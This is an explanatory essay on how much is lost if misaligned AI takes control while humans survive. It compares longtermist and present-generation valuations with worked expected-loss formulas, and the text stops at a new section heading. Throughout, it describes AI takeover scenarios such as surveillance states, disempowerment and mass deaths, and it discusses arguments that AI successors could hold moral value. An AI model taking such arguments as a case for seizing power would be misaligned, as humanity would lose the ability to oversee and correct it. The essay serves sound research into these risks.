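# How Much Is Lost If Humans Survive AI but Lose Control? Longtermist and Present-Generation Estimates

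## Surviving without control, and two ways to count the loss

Survival without control is a possible outcome of advanced artificial intelligence in which most living humans survive but humanity permanently loses the power to decide its future. This outcome and human extinction could both follow if people build AI systems far more capable than themselves and those systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. Forecasters usually consider the two outcomes together and often give one probability for both. Estimating how much humanity stands to lose also requires judging how bad it would be to live on without control, and people who agree about the probability can disagree widely about that.

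Much of the disagreement is about whose losses to count. Some people count every generation that might live, and they consider losing control nearly as bad as extinction because humanity loses its long future either way. Others count only people alive now, so they consider the loss much smaller if those people survive.

### Three outcomes

Extinction here means that every human dies and there are no successors that humans chose. Cases with chosen successors don't count because some people would be content for humanity to decide to become something no longer recognisably human. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an informal set of estimates from an AI safety group, also leaves such informed choices out of its extinction figure.

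In the calculations below, a good future is one where people survive and keep the power to decide what happens next. It may contain plenty of misery and bad decisions, but humans can still correct them.

In a definition that appears in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the researcher Dung uses "permanent disempowerment" for any condition in which, permanently, "humanity is unable to determine its own future". The definition does not specify how people would live. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), Sienicki and Sienicki point out that humanity could lose its influence over civilisation while people go on living in material comfort. This could happen without any disaster, as institutions might hand over one decision after another until no realistic way back remained. In their view, delegation alone would not be enough as long as people could still replace the systems or revise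 the arrangement. Control could also be lost abruptly in an AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power, whether or not people die.

*Quick polls on AGI doom*, an online poll that a forum user wrote in December 2025, describes very different ways humans could survive without control. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) In one scenario, the AI takes control without bloodshed and runs a surveillance state to stop humans from building a rival or leaving for space, while human welfare rises quickly. In a milder one, it prevents the same things less intrusively. In another, it freezes everyone while its industry overheats the Earth, then thaws them once the planet has recovered.

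These three outcomes are enough to show where the valuation enters the calculation, but they do not cover every possibility. Sienicki and Sienicki treat an irreversible collapse of civilisation as a separate endpoint, and a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity and still leave the survivors in charge. Anyone who thinks these outcomes are likely can add a term for them.

### Why one probability often covers two of them

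These forecasts are usually called "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. The term reached a mass audience in September 2026, when a researcher's post about resigning from the AI company Anthropic drew more than 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "doom" as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, and the forecasts it cites cover different outcomes. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had earlier given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", without making clear what that would include. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, was more careful. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, Christiano expects them to lose control of it permanently, and says "most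 people could die" if that happens. An estimate of how much is lost should treat these outcomes separately, because Christiano expects the loss of control but only thinks the deaths are possible.

Researchers have combined extinction and disempowerment even in formal surveys. Respondents to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of published AI researchers, gave a single probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Someone who answered 10% might have meant nine percentage points for extinction and one for disempowerment, or the reverse.

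There are two reasons for merging extinction with survival without control. One is a value judgement. The literature on existential catastrophe defines it as the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which covers both outcomes, so a writer who cares mainly about that potential has little use for separate figures. The other reason is a prediction. Dung thinks extinction is the most likely form that permanent disempowerment by AI would take, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* lists Dung's scenario under human extinction, priced at $543.5 trillion. If Dung is right, most of the probability belongs under extinction, and there is little need to estimate how bad survival would be. The prediction is open to dispute, though. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the hypothesised outcomes of losing control vary in severity, include both marginalisation and extinction,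 and need not be catastrophic.

The opposite confusion arises when people don't count survival without control as "doom", so they can give a modest probability of doom despite a bleak forecast. *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* describes a case in which AIs leave humanity the Solar System and keep the rest of some four billion reachable galaxies. Many people would not call that doom, but it is an existential catastrophe by the standard definition, so the same person can put doom at 20% and existential catastrophe at 90–98%. In the December 2025 poll, about 80% of 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. The median answers were 15% for a catastrophe with mass loss of life, 15% for disempowerment without one, and 15% for doom overall, which left out the disempowerment. With so few respondents (some questions drew only five to seven), the percentages are a very weak measure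 of opinion, but they illustrate how the word "doom" misleads.

### Expected loss and the loss weight

The standard way to combine probabilities with stakes comes from expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines an act's expected utility as the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Expected loss is calculated the same way, by multiplying the loss from each outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

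Losses need a unit. If extinction counts as 1 and a good future as 0, the sum is

E = p(extinction) + w × p(survival without control)

where E is the expected loss and w, the loss weight, is the loss from survival without control as a fraction of the loss from extinction. At w = 1 the two are equally bad. At w = 0 survival without control costs nothing. The weight can also leave that range: someone who imagines an AI keeping people alive in torment will want a w above 1, and someone who thinks people would live better under AI rule than they otherwise would will want it below 0.

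### Two ways of setting the weight

Longtermist accounting includes losses to all future generations as well as to people alive today. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that the supercluster of galaxies containing the Milky Way could hold 10²³ biological humans, assuming about ten billion people around an average star. The roughly eight billion people now alive are a tiny fraction of that number, so whether they survive the loss of that future barely changes the total loss. This pushes w towards 1, provided that what the AIs do with the galaxies is worth little.

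Present-generation accounting counts only losses to people alive now, which makes extinction a finite disaster. Bostrom estimated the loss at about 40 years of life for each of the six billion people then living, so preventing extinction would be very important "but not completely dominating" compared with poverty and disease. Survivors of a takeover keep those years, so w falls towards 0, though not necessarily all the way, because people can lose a good deal without dying.

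The philosophical case for counting only people alive today usually rests on the person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for particular people, so failing to create future people is no loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes Derek Parfit's summary, "what is bad must be bad for someone", and cites Jan Narveson's remark that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about creating happy people.

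The person-affecting view also covers people who do not exist yet but will, though Bostrom explains that this adds little in practice. Anything big enough to change the far future also changes who conceives children and when, and therefore which people come to exist, so the choice hardly ever leaves a particular future person worse off. This also leads to the best-known objection to the view. Parfit imagined a generation that uses up its resources and leaves its distant descendants much poorer. Those descendants would not have existed had the generation been thriftier, so the view implies that nobody is worse off, yet the waste seems plainly wrong. One can use present-generation accounting without settling this dispute, since a government may think that it answers to living citizens, and anyone who discounts the future steeply reaches nearly the same conclusions.

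Both counts also need a baseline, the outcome against which a loss is measured. For cost-benefit analysis of regulations, the Mercatus Center's *Baselines* describes this as a realistic picture of the world without the regulation. The choice is harder for AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, denies that any baseline is risk-free, since about 170,000 people already die every day. Compared with life today, a person who lives comfortably under AI rule has lost little and may have gained. If the baseline is instead life after AI goes well, with cures for ageing that people under AI rule never receive, the same person may have lost most of a very long life.

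Longtermists also face a version of this problem. In the comments on *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, one commenter thought it absurd to put the loss of galaxies that nobody owns in the same class as everyone's violent death, because people judge the future against their present situation. The reply was that humanity is the only known claimant to those galaxies, and that this claim is the status quo until someone builds AGI.

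The choice of baseline also affects the formula. A good future has a loss of 0 only when it is the baseline. Measured from life today, it would be a gain, and the formula would need another term with a minus sign to include it. The simple form omits that term.

### The same forecast under both counts

Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a probability of 10%, survival without control 30%, and a good future 60%. Let w be the loss from survival without control as a fraction of the loss from extinction. A longtermist who sets w at 0.95 gets an expected loss of 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.385, or 38.5% of the loss from certain extinction. Someone who counts only people alive today, and who thinks survivors would lose nothing, sets w at 0 and gets 10% from the same forecast.

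The choice of w changes both the size of the loss and where it comes from. At w = 0.95, survival without control accounts for 28.5 of the 38.5 points, nearly three quarters of the total, while at w = 0 it accounts for none. For this forecaster, the two outcomes contribute equally when w is one third.

The two percentages are shares of different totals, however. In the longtermist count, 100% is the whole human future, while in the present-generation count it is the remaining lives of about eight billion people. In absolute terms, the longtermist loss of 38.5% is therefore vastly more than four times the present-generation loss of 10%. The percentages are useful for comparing outcomes within one count.

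So far everyone either dies or survives, which is too neat, since a takeover might kill a large part of humanity and spare the rest. Let f be the fraction who die in the outcomes that stop short of extinction, and s the loss to each survivor as a fraction of the loss from dying. Then, for people now alive,

w = f + (1 − f) × s

The author of the Redwood Research notes guesses that an AI takeover would have a 25% chance of causing literal extinction, and that about 35% of people would die in the other 75% of cases. The expected death toll is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or roughly half of everyone alive. The author calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative, and counts drastic changes to a person's mind without consent as "death". Even so, if f = 0.35 and survivors lose nothing, w is 0.35 and the invented forecast yields 20.5%, about double the earlier figure. The longtermist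 weight hardly changes, because a few billion deaths are a tiny part of what a longtermist counts.

| Loss weight (w) | From extinction | From survival without control | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody dies, survivors lose nothing) | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.35 (35% die, survivors lose nothing) | 10% | 10.5% | 20.5% |
| 0.95 (most long-term value lost) | 10% | 28.5% | 38.5% |
| 1 (as bad as extinction) | 10% | 30% | 40% |

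Timing also affects the extinction term. The Redwood figure covers any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years. If the last humans died 200 years from now, people alive today would have died long before, assuming ordinary lifespans, so a present-generation estimate should not count that extinction at the full value of 1.

The loss weight w depends partly on facts, such as how many people die, how the rest live, and what the AIs go on to do. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith allows that someone who is optimistic about the future misaligned systems would create should think disempowerment is a much smaller loss. But even a complete description of that future would not settle how much it matters that humans did not choose it, or whether people who never come to exist have lost anything. Setting w therefore requires a value judgement. Forecasters who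 leave w out tend to make that judgement implicitly. For example, anyone who reads a merged 40% chance of "doom" as an expected loss of 40% has set w at 1.

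## Why longtermists count survival without control as almost total loss

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of the world's people and one that kills everyone. He thought the step from 99% to 100% was much worse than the step from peace to 99%, though he expected most people to disagree. With eight billion people alive, the 99% war would kill about 7.9 billion, and killing everyone would add 80 million deaths. But the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so killing the last 1% might also prevent nearly all of human history.

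Parfit expected utilitarians to agree, since they would regret the lost happiness of later generations. He also had in mind people who care most about science, art and progress towards a just world, because the greatest achievements in these areas probably lie in the future. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on adding up happiness, although most later versions of the argument add up lives.

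The same reasoning applies to an AI takeover in which nobody dies. The 99% war is a lesser disaster than the war that kills everyone only because its survivors can rebuild, and people who have permanently lost control may never be able to. If their descendants lose nearly everything they could have had, the takeover is nearly as bad as the war that kills everyone, even though it causes no deaths. This is the longtermist case for setting the loss weight w close to 1.

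### A future among the stars

Parfit's billion years were on Earth, but in *Astronomical Waste* Bostrom assumed that people would eventually settle other stars and estimated how many lives would be lost by delaying. If our supercluster of galaxies could hold 10²³ biological humans, each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion lives. If minds could run on computers powered by the stars, each century of delay would lose about 10³⁸ lives. Bostrom says only the enormous size of these figures matters.

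Bostrom argues that utilitarians should put safety first, even though such numbers seem to call for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays people can realistically influence last years or decades. Cutting the risk of total failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because ten million years is only 1% of a billion. Bostrom counts as failure any outcome that permanently and drastically curtails the potential of intelligent life from Earth, even if nobody dies. If humanity survives but never reaches the galaxies, they will hold no more human lives than if it had gone extinct.

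### Existential catastrophes that people survive

That wording comes from a paper published a year earlier. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The paper sorts such outcomes into four kinds:

- **Bangs** are sudden disasters that wipe out intelligent life.
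- **Crunches** leave humans alive but permanently unable to develop into something greater.
- **Shrieks** produce an advanced civilisation that achieves only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable.
- **Whimpers** are slow, irreversible slides in which the things people value all but disappear.

A badly designed superintelligence appears under two of these headings. The result is a bang if it annihilates humanity, and can be a shriek, which people may survive, if it takes over and pursues its faulty goals. Bostrom compares this to individual lives, where "terminal" outcomes include death, a lifetime prison sentence and severe, permanent brain injury. By contrast, a Nazi-style regime that ruled the world for a decade would be horrible but "endurable", since humanity could eventually recover.

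Bostrom later revised the second half of the definition to "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines existential risks more briefly as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Besides extinction, Ord also includes a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and dystopias in which people are "locked into a failed world with no way back".

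People in such a world might not think it had failed. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a forum post for the research group Convergence Analysis, reproduces a passage in which Ord considers a future that merely locks in the present state of civilisation. He counts this as an existential catastrophe if humanity could have achieved far more. By this standard, an AI that kept everyone at today's level of comfort for ever would cause an existential catastrophe. In Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from Ord's book, he gives two fictional examples of attempts at utopia that go wrong. One is the shallow society of *Brave New World*, and the other is the disempowerment of *With Folded Hands*, a story about robots that protect people from doing almost anything for themselves. Ord regards even these as something like best cases, because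 they assume that the developers were trying to give the AI human values.

However, none of these definitions determines w, because they only classify outcomes as existential catastrophes or not, while w is a matter of degree. Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague and requires only that very little of humanity's potential remain. The Convergence Analysis post proposes that "the vast majority" must be destroyed and puts smaller permanent losses in a separate category. If an AI left humanity 30% of the reachable universe, that might not be an existential catastrophe, but someone who values the future in proportion to its resources would still set w at 0.7.

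Greaves (2023, *Concepts of existential catastrophe*) explores definitions on which an existential catastrophe is any event roughly as bad as premature human extinction, or worse. On these definitions, an outcome qualifies only if its w is close to 1, so calling it an existential catastrophe can't be evidence for that value of w. We need a separate argument for how much value the outcome destroys.

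### From lost lives to a loss weight

The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, made an early comparison of immediate deaths with lost future lives. Some people feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. A group of physicists tried to reassure them by putting the probability below 2 in 100 million over ten years. Kent multiplied that bound by the six billion people then alive and got up to 120 expected deaths, a toll that no experiment would be allowed to knowingly cause.

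Kent then added future generations, assuming a population of ten billion, another billion years on Earth and lives of a hundred years:

10¹⁰ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 10² years per life = 10¹⁷ lives

The arithmetic is correct. The total is ten million times the immediate deaths if those are also rounded to ten billion, about 17 million times with the six billion people alive at the time, and 12.5 million times with today's eight billion. The calculation treats humanity's survival for the next billion years as certain, though Kent supposes only a "reasonable chance" that humanity lasts that long. Even if that chance were 1%, the expected loss would be 10¹⁵ lives, or 100,000 for every person in a population of ten billion.

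Survival without control needs two more quantities. Let F be the value of all future lives and P the value of the lives of people now alive. Let k be the share of F that humanity keeps after losing control, and d the share of P that it loses. Then

w = ((1 − k) × F + d × P) ÷ (F + P)

With Kent's round numbers, F is 10¹⁷ and P is 10¹⁰. If humanity keeps none of the future but everyone now alive lives on unharmed, w is 0.9999999. If everyone now alive also dies, w rises to 1. Whether the present generation survives therefore changes w by one part in ten million, so w is approximately 1 − k.

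That makes k the number to estimate, and Kent's future is not large enough to make k low. If AIs kept ten billion people on Earth in comfort for the next billion years, all 10¹⁷ lives would still take place. Then k would be 1 and w would be about 0, unless a life is worth much less when humanity has no control. A longtermist usually needs a future far larger than the Earth to put w near 1 for a comfortable survival. By Bostrom's figures, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people, and ten billion is only one ten-trillionth of that.

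### Living well on a billionth of the universe

Vladimir Nesov, a writer on the forum LessWrong, describes this kind of comfortable loss in *Levels of Doom* (2025), which distinguishes eutopia, disempowerment and extinction. In eutopia, people have the resources and freedom to become far more capable beings if they choose, with "no hard ceiling on relevance in the long run". Under disempowerment, humanity survives and people may live very well, but their relevance is permanently limited.

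The argument for expecting both survival and confinement depends on how many resources the AIs would have to give up. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, also from 2025, Nesov argues that superintelligent AIs would have no use for humans and so no reason to exploit them as people exploit farm animals. Keeping humanity alive would take almost none of the AIs' resources, so even a faint concern for human welfare might be enough, much as people would probably not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if they could save it easily and safely. Giving humanity a large part of the universe would take far more resources, and a faint concern would not be enough for that. One commenter replied that this outcome requires a narrow range of concern, since humans would die out if the AIs cared slightly less and the AIs would share power if they cared slightly more.

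Nesov defines disempowerment mainly in terms of resources. Nesov assumes that any lasting human future will be under a superintelligent government, even if people align it with their interests. In this view, eutopia differs from disempowerment in how many resources humanity gets to use and how far people can grow. Someone who values self-government for its own sake might define disempowerment differently.

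Humanity could keep a tiny share of the reachable universe and still support far more people than are alive today. One billionth of the four billion reachable galaxies is four galaxies. At roughly 100 billion stars per galaxy and ten billion people per star, they could hold 4 × 10²¹ people, about 500 billion times the present population. But if value is linear in resources, so that doubling the resources always doubles the value, humanity would have kept only one billionth of its potential, making k 0.000000001 and w 0.999999999. If humanity kept only the Solar System, it would have one star out of about 4 × 10²⁰, and w would be even closer to 1.

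If the value of the future is the total value of the lives in it, it can grow linearly with resources, because twice as many stars can support twice as many equally good lives. This is true even if extra resources do little for any one person. Bostrom observes that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people of far more modest means, but a civilisation with more resources than its members can use can support more members. Resources have diminishing returns for humanity as a whole only if the value of the future grows more slowly than the number of good lives in it. Someone who cares mainly about variety or great discoveries might believe this, since the four-billionth galaxy may add little that the others lack.

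How much diminishing returns lower w depends on how steeply returns diminish. In each row below, all four billion galaxies have a combined value of 1, and the table ignores any value the AIs create with the galaxies humans don't get.

| How value grows with resources | w if humanity keeps four galaxies | w if humanity keeps the Solar System |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 0.999999999 | Almost exactly 1 |
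| As the square root | 0.99997 | Almost exactly 1 |
| As the tenth root | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| As the logarithm of (1 + number of stars) | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| Not at all beyond one star | 0 | 0 |

Mildly diminishing returns make almost no difference to w. If value grows with the square root of resources, a hundred times the resources produce ten times the value, and w still rounds to 1. Value would have to grow as slowly as the thirtieth root of resources for four galaxies to be worth half as much as four billion galaxies. If value grows logarithmically, w falls much more, but the size of the drop depends on the unit used to measure resources. If the unit is the sunlight that reaches the Earth, about half a billionth of the Sun's output, w for the Solar System falls from 0.99 to about 0.69.

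Many people would say that some kinds of value level off and others keep growing. Bostrom thinks the argument still holds if a significant part of what matters keeps growing. Suppose variety stops increasing once humanity fills one galaxy, but happiness grows with every new star. If both count on the same scale, happiness will eventually account for nearly all the value, and w will return towards 1. Avoiding this requires giving variety a fixed share of the total value, however large the universe is.

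### "Doom" or "humanity is fine"

A person could accept every number in the table's first row and still say that humanity would be fine with four galaxies. Nesov notes that many people already feel both disempowered and content, so a future in which AIs hold the power doesn't seem like much of a change to them. They may see little difference between disempowerment and eutopia.

Nesov thinks this causes people to argue past each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky is a prominent advocate of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone. Critics often answer that AIs would probably keep some humans alive. But many of Yudkowsky's arguments would still imply disempowerment if the AIs cared about humans just enough to preserve them. The critics' reply therefore counters the prediction of extinction without showing that people would keep control, which is enough only for someone who thinks disempowerment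 is acceptable.

Nesov describes the reverse confusion, in which people who are chiefly worried about extinction talk of "existential risk", a broader term that is easier to defend and that includes outcomes some listeners would welcome. Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint that "existential" is a poor name for disasters that don't end anyone's existence, but keeps the term for continuity with earlier work. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, recommend saying "extinction risk" when that is what is meant.

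The two sides also measure from different baselines, so clearer vocabulary would not settle the disagreement. Four galaxies would be an immense gain over life today but an almost total loss compared with four billion galaxies. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord, who concedes that it may seem strange to call a future catastrophic merely because it falls far short of the best one. He responds with the example of parents who choose not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer immediately, but the parents may have locked in a terrible outcome.

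The comparison supports measuring a loss against what might have been, but it is less persuasive when applied to the galaxies. The child exists and will grow up to be worse off, whereas most of the people who would have filled those galaxies will never exist. Someone could therefore condemn the parents and still deny that leaving the galaxies empty wrongs anybody.

### The premises behind a weight near 1

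That reply rejects the premise that future people count. In an essay left unfinished in 2017, Parfit described optimists who believe most lives are worth living but, because they hold a person-affecting view, don't think it would be bad if human history ended. On that view F drops out of the formula, and w depends on what happens to people now alive. Kent took the opposite view and saw no good reason to prefer an unknown contemporary to an unknown successor. British guidelines on radioactive waste gave this some support by calling for people at any future time to be protected at least as well as people today.

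The argument also requires that future people count without a steep discount for time. Bostrom allows that it can absorb some discounting, but a seemingly ordinary rate of 1% a year undoes Kent's version. At that rate, a billion years of steady population are worth about as much as a hundred undiscounted years, so Kent's 10¹⁷ future lives shrink to the equivalent of 10¹⁰, no more than the number of present people in the same calculation. The future lives must also be worth living. Bostrom assumes they would be, because a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably provide at least tolerable conditions.

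The next premise is that value keeps growing with resources, at least as fast as in the upper rows of the table. This premise matters most when survivors are comfortable and numerous. If they are miserable or very few, little value remains under most assumptions about returns, and w can be near 1 even without counting distant galaxies.

The loss must also be permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that uses mass surveillance to rule the Earth for thousands of years, until a supervolcano kills everyone. They place the existential catastrophe at the start of the regime, because escape was impossible from then on and some disaster was bound to end humanity eventually. In a second version, escape is unlikely but possible, so they define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Entering the regime would be one such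 catastrophe, and losing the last hope of escape would be another.

If humans had a 20% chance of recovering everything after an AI takeover, the expected loss would be about 80% of the loss from extinction. Survival without control is permanent by definition, so a forecaster can account for possible recovery by lowering the probability of that outcome. Lowering w for the same reason would count the chance of recovery twice. Greaves points out that someone living shortly after a takeover could not be certain that it was permanent, and a forecaster today has even less evidence.

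Finally, the argument assumes that AI successors create little value with the resources they take. Longtermists need not care only about biological humans. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, another post for Convergence Analysis, quotes Ord explaining that "humanity" in the definitions is not meant to exclude the value of successors to *Homo sapiens*. Greaves likewise argues that replacement by another kind of being need not be a catastrophe if that being is intelligent and sentient. Even replacement by AIs that felt nothing need not be a catastrophe if they created large numbers of other beings with good lives.

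The effect on w depends on which kind of extinction is used for comparison. Suppose the AIs would achieve 30% of the value that humans could have achieved with the same galaxies. If they take over and leave humanity a negligible share, about 70% of the potential value is lost. If they kill everyone and then use the galaxies in the same way, the loss is also about 70%, so w stays close to 1 even though both outcomes are less bad than they first appeared. But if an asteroid kills everyone before anyone builds such AIs, all of the potential value is lost, so w is about 0.7.

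## Disputes about how much long-term value survives

Someone can care about every future generation and still reject a loss weight near 1. The weight w measures how bad survival without control is relative to extinction, so it falls if much of the future's value survives the loss of control. It also changes if extinction would destroy only part of that value, or if some futures are worse than no future.

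### Maxipok and all-or-nothing futures

Bostrom condensed the longtermist case into a rule of thumb called Maxipok, under which people acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule divides all possible futures into only two categories, so it groups a takeover that leaves people comfortable on Earth with one that kills them, and a mediocre free civilisation with a magnificent one.

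Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Assadi, accepts that the long-term future matters most but rejects Maxipok. In its main example, terrorists could use engineered diseases to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the chance of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in authoritarian control that makes the future permanently 5% less valuable. If a future with neither problem is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. Maxipok still favours the government, because a 5% loss is not an existential catastrophe. In the terms used here, the government is a certain outcome with a loss weight of 0.05, so its expected loss is five times that of a 1% chance of extinction.

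Maxipok would be safe to follow if every likely future were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. If it held, nobody could make the future 5% better or worse, and people could only change the odds of getting a nearly best future. Bostrom himself said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

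One reason to believe in Dichotomy is that, as Bostrom suggested, many sufficiently good civilisations might converge towards the best path over time. A society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would then go on to achieve 90%. MacAskill and Assadi object that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it for fear of changing. The same could be true of an AI in power. But if AIs did converge, little would be lost by losing control to them, so convergence supports a w near 1 only if it happens among humans and not among the AIs that displace them.

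Value might also have a ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people, and grant that it seems to have at least a significant fraction of the value of the best possible future. By their common-sense intuitions, no future is good enough to justify trading this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. They doubt that such a ceiling rescues Dichotomy, since it would have to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to get near it, yet high enough that the present world is far below it. For w, a low ceiling counts against the longtermist case. An AI that took the galaxies and left humanity a well-run Solar System could provide most of the common-sense utopia, apart from whatever value lies in people governing themselves.

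The third argument is that the best use of resources might be so much better than any other that all other uses are worth almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources, which a hedonist might take to be the most efficient computer for generating pleasure. The evidence they find for such a large gap is thin. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and in one survey more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Against it, the perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may behave similarly. They are agnostic. If valorium is that much better than everything else, AIs with no interest in it would leave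 almost nothing of value, but so would free humans who never made it.

MacAskill and Assadi object more generally that different groups may divide up the stars. If some use their share well and others badly, the total value can fall anywhere between nothing and the best possible, depending on how much each group gets. MacAskill and Assadi add that anyone unsure whether Dichotomy is true should usually expect a spread of outcomes, because averaging a two-peaked distribution with a smooth one gives intermediate outcomes some probability.

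Readers of the paper replied that Maxipok, as a rule of thumb, is neither true nor false and should be judged by whether it gives better advice than other rules. It also has a political advantage, since rival governments could agree not to end the world far more easily than they could agree on which values to make permanent. Another reply was that a weaker form of Dichotomy survives, because most arrangements that could become permanent and lead away from the best futures might leave less than 10% of the value, which would make them existential catastrophes too. If so, w is at least 0.9 for most of them. If thousands of groups divided up space instead of a handful, their good and bad choices might also average out to about the same total every time.

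That last reply doesn't help much with AI takeover, where one party holds nearly everything. The weaker Dichotomy is harder to dismiss, but it is an intuition about which arrangements are likely, and nobody has given much evidence for it.

### Averaging over a range of outcomes

If humanity could keep any share of the future's value after losing control, w is the average share lost. Suppose a forecaster thinks humanity would have an 80% chance of keeping almost none of the value, a 15% chance of keeping a tenth and a 5% chance of keeping half. The average share kept is 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 4%, so w is 0.96. Allowing for partial losses therefore makes a low w possible but doesn't guarantee one. For w to be as low as 0.5, the forecaster would have to expect humanity to keep half the value on average, and a few unlikely scenarios in which it keeps a lot aren't enough to raise the average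 that far.

Doubts about what humans would do with their freedom have a larger effect. Suppose the best possible future is worth 1, the future after a takeover is worth 0.05, and humans who kept control would achieve only 0.2 on average, because they too might quarrel, settle on bad values or waste most of what they own. Measured against the best possible future, the takeover loses 95% of the value. Measured against what humans would have achieved, extinction with nothing afterwards loses 0.2 and the takeover loses 0.15, so w is 0.15 ÷ 0.2 = 0.75. The future under AI is worth the same in both calculations, and w is lower in the second only because the future under human control is assumed to be worth less.

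### Value in a future run by AIs

The 0.05 in that example might come from human lives under AI rule, or from whatever the AIs do with the rest of the universe. Paul Christiano considered the second possibility in 2018. He called an AI a "good successor" if he would rather hand it the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an AI that does what people want. If extinction is worth 0 and a future with the aligned AI is worth 1, a future with a good successor must be worth more than 0.9.

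Christiano thought some misaligned AIs might pass this test. He guessed that the AIs' own flourishing would recover 25% of the expected value lost by building them, though he said more thought could move the figure to 0% or above 90%. He also distinguished between an AI having experiences that matter morally and an AI wanting good things, which people sympathetic to AIs tend to conflate. A conscious AI could deserve kindness and still fill the galaxies with something worthless. Optimists compare AIs to children who will go off and make their own strange art, but Christiano found it just as realistic to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through space in pursuit of something like profit.

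Christiano's case for the better kind of successor began with the golden rule. Many people would hesitate to wrong the inhabitants of another star system just because humans got there first, and a misaligned AI may be in a similar position. He then imagined a civilisation that simulates the evolution of intelligent beings, tests whether they are kind, and hands its world to them. If every kind civilisation did this, they would in effect swap worlds and all avoid the 10% risk of extinction. He conceded that the scheme was hopelessly impractical, but used it to show that at least one sort of unaligned successor could be acceptable. He still preferred an aligned AI because it would give people time to think before they did anything irreversible.

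A later essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, is more hopeful about the AIs that companies are likely to build. It argues that consciousness may not be rare, since octopuses and humans seem to have evolved it separately after descending from a primitive flatworm, and that the leading theories explain it by kinds of information processing that advanced AIs would probably share. AIs trained on human writing would also pick up human concepts of what is valuable. The essay also argues that humans can't be relied on to create the most value by utilitarian standards. Few are total utilitarians, most want wealth and comfort for themselves and their families, and many would preserve nature where a utilitarian might prefer to fill the land with happy minds. The essay concludes that alignment work is plausibly close to neutral from a total utilitarian standpoint, but it still favours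 alignment for the sake of people already alive.

Whether this is right depends largely on where most future minds would come from. The essay assumes they would be by-products of economic production, which would look similar whether humans or AIs were in charge. Critics expect that most would be created deliberately to have good lives, in which case it matters a great deal who is choosing. Christiano similarly argued that if nobody is aiming for worthwhile experiences, there will probably be far fewer of them than there could have been.

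If AI successors have value, both terms of the formula for expected loss shrink, since AIs could settle the galaxies whether or not they had killed everyone. Take the earlier forecast of 10% for extinction and 30% for survival without control, and assume that AIs cause all of the extinction and leave survivors a negligible share. If the AIs' future is worthless, the expected loss is 40% of the human future. If it is worth a quarter as much as the human one, each outcome loses only 75%, and the total is

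0.10 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.30

At 90%, the top of Christiano's range, the total falls to 4%, though w stays near 1 throughout.

If the AIs' future is worth exactly as much as the human one, the long-term losses vanish from both outcomes, which then differ only in how many people die in the takeover. A longtermist would end up with the same w as someone who counts only people alive today. But the two futures would have to be almost exactly equal in value. With 10¹⁷ future lives at stake, a difference of one part in ten million already outweighs the deaths of eight billion people. "Plausibly neutral" describes uncertainty about which future is better, and a small lean either way would bring the long-term effects back, possibly as gains instead of losses.

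### Outcomes worse than extinction

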